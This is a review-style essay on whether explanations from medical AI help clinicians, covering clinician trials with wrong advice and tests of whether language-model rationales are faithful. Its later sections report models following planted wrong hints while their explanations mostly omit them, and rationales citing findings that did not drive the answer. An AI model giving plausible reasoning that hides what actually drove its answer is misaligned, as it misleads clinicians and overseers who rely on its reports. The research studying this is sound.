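|---|---|---|
| Reject every implausible claim | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every claim | 50 | 950 |
| Accept after one supportive study | 40 | about 48 |
| Accept after two independent supportive studies | 32 | about 2 |

Rejecting implausible explanations is right 95% of the time, so it is a sensible default for a doctor treating a patient today. In research, the same rule would discard every discovery, but accepting every implausible explanation would let in 19 errors for each discovery. A better policy is to keep implausible explanations out of treatment decisions and test the promising ones, although even two studies would miss 18 of the 50 true claims.

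Blackman and Veerapen consider discovery a side issue because the main purpose of clinical AI is care. That is a reason not to require explanations for the sake of discovery, but it leaves open what a hospital should do with a surprising explanation.

The probability that a novel claim is true after one supportive study depends heavily on the share of novel claims that are true to begin with. If that share is 1%, the study raises the probability to 14%, and if it is 20%, the study raises it to 80%. Nobody has measured this share for explanations of medical AI.

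### Tumour cells beside fat

One unexpected feature that held up came from a network trained to predict survival from unannotated slides of bowel cancer. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* describes how researchers grouped small patches of the slides that the network represented similarly, then checked which group was associated with the highest predicted risk. That group showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat.

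Pathologists had independently identified a similar warning sign, in which tumour cells at the tumour's edge touch fat cells with no supporting tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared this sign with the network's feature. Of 175 published patches with the feature, 117 also showed the pathologists' sign, including the 25 most typical. None of 125 patches without the feature showed the sign.

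Other evidence came from outside the network. Pathologists learned to recognize the feature themselves, and their scores for it were linked to survival. Reitsam and colleagues also found that higher activity of two genes involved in handling fat seemed to be associated with a worse prognosis. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, concluded that direct contact between tumour and fat cells predicts worse outcomes, though every study it included was retrospective.

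This shows that the feature is real tissue with a link to prognosis, but not that contact with fat makes the cancer more dangerous. The network's version may also be too broad. Among patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, Reitsam and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between those with the network's feature and those without it.

### The virus that was not there

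The adrenal cancer model came from a 2020 study that reported distinctive microbes in 32 of 33 cancer types. Most of its models were 95% to 100% accurate. But many relied on microbes that made no sense in human disease, including some known only from the ocean or extreme environments. This made Gihawi and colleagues suspicious, so they reanalysed the raw data to test the study's claim.

They found two errors. First, the original team had matched DNA fragments from the tumours against a microbe database that did not include the human genome. Some bacterial genomes in such databases contain mislabelled human DNA, so human fragments were counted as bacterial. The original study reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder cancer sample, but the reanalysis found 36. In one tumour, Gihawi and colleagues found that at least 98% of the fragments matching *Streptococcus* or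 another supposedly abundant microbe were human.

The second error explains the shrimp virus finding. The original team had adjusted all the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and the adjustment turned zeros into different numbers for different cancers. It gave 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours the same value for the virus, 3.078874655. A cut-off at that value would pick out those 71 and wrongly include only 77 of the other samples, out of more than 17,000. The model had learned a pattern that the data processing had accidentally created.

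The original team defended its findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), citing support from an independent set of patients and papers from other laboratories. *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science* reports that *Nature* retracted the 2020 study later that year, but adds that the case is no reason to disregard every faint microbial signal.

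More than a dozen other studies had built on the original one. One of them, by Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, had used the same data to predict survival and drug response. They retracted it because they could not reproduce their results with an updated analysis (*Retraction Note*, 2025). Studies that share faulty data are not independent tests. They can support a false claim far more often than the 5% in the worked example, and if they support false claims as often as true ones, even a dozen of them do not change the probability that a claim is true.

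## What clinicians do with right and wrong explanations

Hospitals seldom find out whether an explanation was right, so they depend on clinicians to notice when the advice or the reason given for it is wrong. Researchers can measure how well clinicians do this by choosing cases with known answers and including some wrong advice.

### A correct explanation of a wrong diagnosis

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with help from an AI system. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. For each of 80 X-rays, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. A quarter of the X-rays came with no explanation, a quarter with a saliency map, a quarter with a written explanation and a quarter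 with both. Participants thought they were using four different systems, but the same network made every suggestion. The team chose the X-rays so that its suggestions were right 70% of the time.

Three experienced radiologists had already rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for factual correctness, meaning how much of its content was clinically true of the film. An explanation that mentions hazy areas at the base of both lungs as a sign of pneumonia deserves a high rating if the film shows them, even if the patient turns out not to have pneumonia. The rating comes closest to measuring scientific correctness. It doesn't measure faithfulness, since radiologists can't see whether the network used those areas, or plausibility, since a medical student may find a false statement convincing. The reference standard is again expert opinion, and the kappas for whether the suggested finding was present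 were only 0.45 to 0.50, even though the team had excluded the films the radiologists disagreed about most.

Crossing the correctness of the advice with that of the explanation gives four situations. Kayser and colleagues illustrate each with a film.

| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Reveals the error: the system wrongly suggests collapsed lung tissue | Misleads: the system wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs |
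| Advice right | Confuses: the system correctly suggests that the patient inhaled food or fluid | Convinces: the system correctly suggests pneumonia |

Averaged over all films, no type of explanation changed accuracy significantly. But when the advice was wrong, participants were less accurate with text alone than with a map alone (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). They were especially likely to go wrong when the text was mostly correct, agreeing with the wrong advice 10.1 points more often than when they had no explanation.

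True statements about the film therefore made a false diagnosis more persuasive, so requiring explanations to be medically correct may not be enough to protect patients. Hazy areas in the lungs can be a sign of pneumonia, fluid or bleeding, so an explanation can describe them accurately and still support the wrong disease. To protect patients, the explanation would also have to be right about why the signs favour one disease over the others.

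Text and map together worked best. When a well-rated explanation accompanied right advice, or a poorly rated one accompanied wrong advice, participants who saw both text and map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some other effects did not. The team did not assign good and bad explanations at random, and the different films that came with each may have differed in difficulty.

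### Heatmaps of deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a biased model. They randomized 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Everyone saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. Half also saw heatmaps.

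One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article by Malcom and Smith, reports that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
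|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmap recovered 2.3 points, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce the harm. The interval includes both a benefit that would undo more than half of the harm and a small additional loss.

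These heatmaps gave clinicians the kind of warning a faithful explanation is supposed to give, but most of the harm remained. One reason may be that clinicians can't tell from a coloured patch over a bone that the model is responding to age. Many also weren't looking for such a problem. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The trial measured diagnoses of written cases, so it can't show how many real patients such a model would harm.

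Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias, and an explanation meant to expose errors has to overcome it.

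### Reasoning from language models

More recent trials have tested written reasoning from language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

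The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors. One can check this by looking at how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model.

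| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw the short answer, which gave almost no explanation. So the reasoning did not clearly help them catch more errors than the short answer did. The step-by-step and short-answer groups differed most in the second column, where the step-by-step group more often accepted a right diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation.

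The groups also received advice of different quality, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. To avoid this problem, Stan and colleagues recommend keeping the predictions the same when comparing people with and without explanations. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. However, this excluded the cases where the advice probably mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning over the short answer.

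In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a newer model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first from the admission record, then after seeing the model's ten most likely diagnoses, and again after reading its reasoning. The model significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the correct disease was missing from the model's output, physicians often failed to improve or did worse than they had alone. Everyone saw the list before the reasoning, so the trial didn't measure the effect of the reasoning on its own.

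In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the layout of an explanation made no difference to doctors' accuracy. They gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases each, with the AI's reasons shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. But the doctors only had to choose between three diagnoses, and they were right 97.5% of the time with a more reliable system and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for any layout to help. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation.

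### Explanations changed to satisfy experts

In most of these studies, researchers used the explanations the system produced. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested explanations they had deliberately made wrong. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors that raised or lowered each dose, using a version of Shapley values that also covers pairs of factors.

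Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and later with both the dose and the explanation. Their average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The second drop, which measures what the explanation added, was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

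For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the factors and their contributions to make the explanations medically implausible, without telling the clinicians. This weakened and sometimes reversed the benefit, especially for junior clinicians. So at least some clinicians did not just ignore the bad explanations and use the AI's dose alone. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so the result doesn't show how much worse the clinicians' doses became.

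The team's correct explanations raise a different problem. Experts had found some original explanations medically unreasonable, so the team added rules that forced the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason to lower the next dose. With the rules, it became a reason to raise the dose, which makes medical sense.

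But the rules changed only the explanation, not the program that calculated the dose. If the program responded to this combination in the wrong direction, the original explanation was faithful, and the new one hides an error that a clinician might have caught.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. Appropriate reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it, requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Clinicians can report that they like an explanation, or feel more confident after reading it, while their accuracy stays the same.

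In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured most of these outcomes in one experiment. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrics doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images.

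Clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, but the second drop was not significant. The explanations slightly increased clinicians' confidence but not their trust or reliance. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on a model estimate that was better than their own, or did not rely on one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases before the explanations and 69.2% with them, but this change was not significant either.

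Participants varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

The table compares what participants reported with how they performed in five of the experiments.

| Experiment | What participants reported | How they performed |
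|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | They ranked text alone first and maps alone last, below no explanation | When the advice was wrong, they were less accurate with text alone than with maps alone |
| Spitzer and colleagues | They found the formats about equally helpful | Accuracy differed between formats |
| Chu and colleagues | They trusted and preferred highlighted text most | The format did not significantly affect accuracy |
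| He and colleagues | Explanations raised their confidence from 7.79 to 8.49 | Accuracy did not improve significantly over the dose alone |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Explanations raised their confidence but not their trust | Accuracy did not improve significantly over the estimate alone |

Participants in the X-ray experiment also guessed that the system with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

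An improvement in appropriate reliance can be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, compared a single overall recommendation with a display that added written explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but this was because people followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

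| | Overall advice only | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

These figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8. If it had been right half the time, the share of appropriate decisions would have been almost the same with the plain advice (55.8%) as with the richer display (56.4%). If it had been right less than about 47% of the time, the richer display would have made decisions worse. If it had been right 95% of the time, the richer display would have raised the share of appropriate decisions by nearly nine points, although people would still have caught fewer of the AI's errors. A trial of a very accurate system can therefore show that explanations improve decisions even if they make clinicians worse at catching the system's mistakes.

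Few studies separate these outcomes. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. An earlier version of the review found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together.

### Why wrong advice gets through

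One proposed reason is that a heatmap marks only a place, so clinicians make up their own explanation of why it matters. A doctor who sees colour over the chest of an 85-year-old may find something there that fits pneumonia. The results of Jabbour and colleagues are compatible with this, but diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure what clinicians thought the maps meant. Researchers could test this idea by asking clinicians to write down what each highlighted region shows before telling them what the model used.

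Another idea is that clinicians check less carefully when an explanation fits their expectations. Kayser and colleagues found that well-rated explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. But participants spent about as long on films with correct explanations as on films with incorrect ones, which gives no sign that they checked less. Time is a crude measure of scrutiny, though, because a doctor can spend it looking for confirmation.

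Fluent text may also persuade people regardless of its content. The X-ray experiment partly supports this, since participants agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when it gave text alone and 63.8% on average otherwise. However, the texts contained information that a map can't show, such as how severe or certain a finding was. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. A direct test would keep the content the same and vary only how fluent and confident the wording is.

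Fluency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the radiology trial, the ranked lists and the step-by-step reasoning were of similar length (about 209 and 189 words on average), but radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diagnoses makes it seem that no others are possible. They did not test this separately, and the model was not always wrong on the same cases in the two groups.

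People may also save effort by relying on mental shortcuts instead of analysing the explanation. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues for this view. The 2021 study also tested designs that force people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people found them less usable. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. This would partly explain why a heatmap of a biased model helps so little, since a clinician at the bedside has no way to find out what the model learned.

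### Where explanations helped

Some studies have found clear benefits. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the AI's advice was always correct, so anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more demanding study that included incorrect advice. Participants given explanations had a higher combined score for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. That score can rise even if people reject fewer errors, as it did with the richer display.

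The best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors comes from the X-ray experiment's results for text and maps together. A map that marked the wrong place could reveal a mistake that the text made sound reasonable. When participants correctly disagreed with the system, they rated less correct maps as more useful. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* likewise found that explanations often raised trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones.

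In the successful cases, the advice was usually right, and the explanation often contained something the user could check against the patient's film or record. Less experienced clinicians typically gained most, as they did with insulin doses. Nicolson and colleagues cite a similar result from Susanne Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations helped non-specialist doctors read X-rays but did not significantly help specialists. In the radiology trial, however, step-by-step reasoning was also associated with higher accuracy among specialists working on cases in their own field.

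Specialists may gain less from an explanation because they already know most of what it contains. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant.

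### What a clinician's approval is worth

A clinician's approval would be good evidence that an explanation is correct if clinicians approved of correct explanations much more often than incorrect ones. The radiology trial allows a rough check if we treat following the diagnosis as approval. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was not. If half of these explanations are correct, learning that a radiologist followed the diagnosis changes the probability that the explanation is correct from 50% to 0.908 / (0.908 + 0.940) ≈ 49%. With the ranked lists, where the difference was largest, the probability would rise only to 54%.

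This calculation has limits because a doctor can accept a diagnosis while thinking the explanation is poor. Ratings of the explanation are a more direct measure, and in the X-ray experiment they reflected factual correctness to some extent. But participants also rated explanations as more useful when they agreed with the system. Among those who agreed with wrong advice, more factually correct explanations got better ratings, so a high rating could accompany a misdiagnosis.

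Clinicians may be better judges of whether an explanation helps them. In the ultrasound experiment, those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve their estimates (the correlation between finding them helpful and the change in error was −0.74). This is weak evidence because there were only ten participants. Nicolson and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

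Experts' approval of an explanation is weakest as evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. Before He and colleagues added their medical rules, experts judged that 52.5% of the items in the insulin explanations were right about the factor, its direction and its size. Afterwards they approved of 74.3%, although the program that calculated the doses had not changed.

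## Explanations written by language models

A language model's rationale makes claims a doctor can look up, such as "trimethoprim can raise creatinine without damaging the kidneys", whereas a saliency map only highlights part of the input. The rationale also reads like a colleague's reasoning, moving from the findings to a diagnosis and ruling out alternatives. But the model may have reached its answer in some other way and written the rationale to fit.

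Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) classed this as "intrinsic interpretability", the category for models that people can understand by design. That would put a chain of thought closer to a readable points score than to a heatmap. It belongs in that category only if the answer depends on the written steps.

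A language model's written reasoning can score well even if it isn't how the model reached its diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models' diagnoses and their reasoning in 3,033 combinations of case and model. Reasoning scored well if it cited the relevant patient data and closely matched an expert panel's reasoning. The two scores never differed by three points or more, and the paper concludes that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". But a model could recognize the disease from a superficial pattern, then write the textbook argument for it and get the same scores.

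### Removing the findings one at a time

Researchers can test a rationale by changing the case:

1. Give the model a clinical case, and record its answer and the findings it cites.
2. Delete one cited finding from the case and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, count the finding as one that drove the answer. If it stays the same, count the finding as decorative.
4. Put the finding back and repeat with the next one.

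This is a deletion test like those for heatmaps, but it removes words instead of patches of an image. Bolla and colleagues define the causal faithfulness score as the share of cited findings whose deletion changes the answer. For the newborn with the heart anomaly, three of the five cited findings changed the answer when deleted, so the score was 0.6.

They asked six models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, giving 900 pairs of model and question. Two of the models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B, specialize in medicine. They also measured consistency by asking each question ten times, and robustness by having GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing the facts. One rewording of the newborn's case changed GPT-4o-mini's answer to a different chromosome defect. Five further analyses used the same data.

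| Model | Correct answers | Same answer when asked again | Similarity of repeated explanations (1 = identical) | Same answer after rewording | Cited concepts that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 0.89 | 84% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 0.83 | 70% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 92% | 0.66 | 86% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 0.88 | 86% | 13% |
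| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 73% | 0.79 | 49% | 28% |

The overall share of 23.3% varied by type of concept: 31.8% for anatomy, 31.1% for treatments, 26.1% for diagnostic concepts, 21.2% for pathology and 19.2% for symptoms. Bolla and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to be careful with explanations that rest mainly on symptoms, and to verify that those symptoms determine the answer.

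The symptom figure is based on 156 cited symptoms, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish it from the anatomy figure but not from the pathology figure. Bolla and colleagues warn that the simple rules used to sort concepts into categories may have misplaced some.

### Why accuracy and agreement did not reveal the problem

A model can be accurate without giving faithful reasons for its answers. MedGemma was the most accurate of the six models, but only 23% of the concepts it cited changed its answer when removed. Across all the models, the share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. Consistency did not indicate faithfulness either, since the more often a model repeated its answer, the less often removing a concept changed it (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a shortcut that reliably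 gives the right answer, then justify the answer with plausible medical language.

Chance may explain part of both results, because language models can give different answers to the same question. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in 73% of runs, so two runs would disagree at least 27% of the time. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. If the removal test used the same random settings as the repeated runs, nearly all of those changes could have happened with nothing removed. For the six models together, chance alone would change at least 12% of answers, about half of the 23.3%.

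Chance would also make explanations of unstable answers look faithful, because those answers change easily whatever the researcher deletes. On questions where MedGemma gave the same answer in fewer than 70% of runs, removing a concept changed the answer 90% of the time. Wrong answers may well be less stable than right ones, which would help explain their higher score.

Agreement between models was also uninformative. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but on average they shared only 8.8% of the concepts that either cited. Two models that agree for unrelated reasons may still be right, but a doctor can't treat the second as confirming the first one's reasoning. The true overlap is probably higher, though. GPT-4o-mini's repeated explanations were very similar as texts but shared only 13% of their cited concepts, which suggests that the comparison counted different names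 for the same finding as different concepts.

### When several findings point to the same answer

The removal test also shares a more basic weakness with deletion tests on images: it can miss clues the model used when those clues overlap. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of three signs: fever, crackling sounds in the lungs and an infiltrate on the X-ray. If a patient has all three and the model cites all three, deleting any one leaves two, so the diagnosis stays the same. The test therefore counts every sign as decorative, even though the model based its diagnosis only on these signs.

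Removing the signs in pairs would show that they matter. But to test every combination of findings in a rationale with five, the model has to answer 31 more times, instead of five when findings are removed one at a time.

Exam questions may be especially prone to this problem because question writers often include several clues to the same disease. Removing a concept changed MiniMax's answer 3.5% of the time on the 102 easiest questions and 38.2% of the time on the 23 hardest. Bolla and colleagues think models rely more on shortcuts when a question is easy, but extra clues in the easy questions would produce the same pattern.

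It can also be unclear what the test removed. Three concepts counted as driving the newborn's diagnosis, but two of them, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, are the model's conclusions and do not appear in the case as the paper prints it. Of the three cited concepts that do describe the baby or her mother, only the heart anomaly changed the answer when removed.

The true share of findings that matter could therefore be higher than 23.3%, because of overlapping clues, or lower, because of chance. The study gives good reason to doubt that a cited finding was necessary for the answer, but it does not show precisely how often one was.

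### Other medical tests

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) accounted for random variation in the answers by asking each question 50 times both before and after removing a finding, then measuring how much the mix of answers changed. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the case so that it read naturally without the finding. For each model, they then calculated the correlation between a finding's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cited it as a reason, which would be 1 for a perfectly faithful model.

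On 30 MedQA cases, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The estimates are rough because there were so few cases, and the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59.

In one case, Claude was asked how to manage the long-term care of a 19-year-old with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival, described as alert and oriented, had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had less than a third as much effect. A doctor would find nothing wrong with those reasons and would have no hint that another finding had influenced the answers more. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method also has trouble when findings are correlated.

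*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They call this a lower bound, because steps can matter in combination.

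Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, because it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The paper reports that removal improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of right answers that were made wrong, and there were few wrong answers to begin with.

In the study's most convincing experiment, the researchers added a wrong hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is option B". The models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. Overlapping clues can't explain this result, because the hint clearly changed the answers and the explanations often left it out.

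Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed case details instead of deleting them. For example, "reports fever" became "does not report fever", or a mild symptom became severe. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these changes neither affected the answer nor appeared in the reasoning.

Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought the original answer had clearly become wrong. The reasoning is harder to defend, because a doctor would expect it to reflect that the fever had gone. The figure was almost the same, 74.3%, when another language model judged the texts by their meaning, which allows for rationales that take account of a fact without repeating it.

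Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning, for instance by deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and let the model continue from there. For 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The models could still see the question, so they may have worked out the answer again. The result shows that the edited steps were unnecessary, but writing out reasoning may still help. Most of the models were small by current standards.

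### A more favourable result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to tests that change one thing at a time and propose a different one. If an explanation is faithful, a reader should be able to use it to predict how the model will answer for a similar patient. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, including patients with possible heart disease or diabetes, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a real person from the same dataset who differed in one or two features. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

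gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models and averaged 43% on the diabetes data. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

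When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain in predicting the first model's behaviour shrank by only 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Most of the gain therefore did not require insight into the model, since a sensible medical argument from any source helps to predict what a sensible model will do. The remaining difference was consistent across all five model families and is evidence that models can report something about their own decisions.

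These results are compatible with the removal tests, because an explanation that cites high glucose and high weight can help a reader predict the answer for the next patient even if deleting the weight alone would not change the answer for this one. But the descriptions were short and the answers were yes or no, so the test was easier than explaining a diagnosis from a full record. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models' diagnostic reasoning was inconsistent across clinically similar cases, which limits how far a doctor can apply an explanation for one patient to another. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* concludes that researchers still need to design a test of faithfulness for free-text records that span many visits.

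### Checking each claim against a source

Doctors can check the medical content of a rationale without access to the model. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of American and Dutch physicians, some said they relied on gut feeling, while others looked at the references. One preferred the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources.

A reference alone is weak evidence for a claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of seven language models, in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. Even when GPT-4o could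 search the web, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives an example from Google's AI-written search summaries. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Exact quotations make a model's claims quicker to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 clinical questions. The models had to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked that each quotation was in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim.

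Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine guideline quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Most of Claude's other claims had partial support, as when a quotation backs the choice of drug but not the dose. When researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims that had lacked full support, but a doctor could not have confirmed those claims from the quotations Claude provided.

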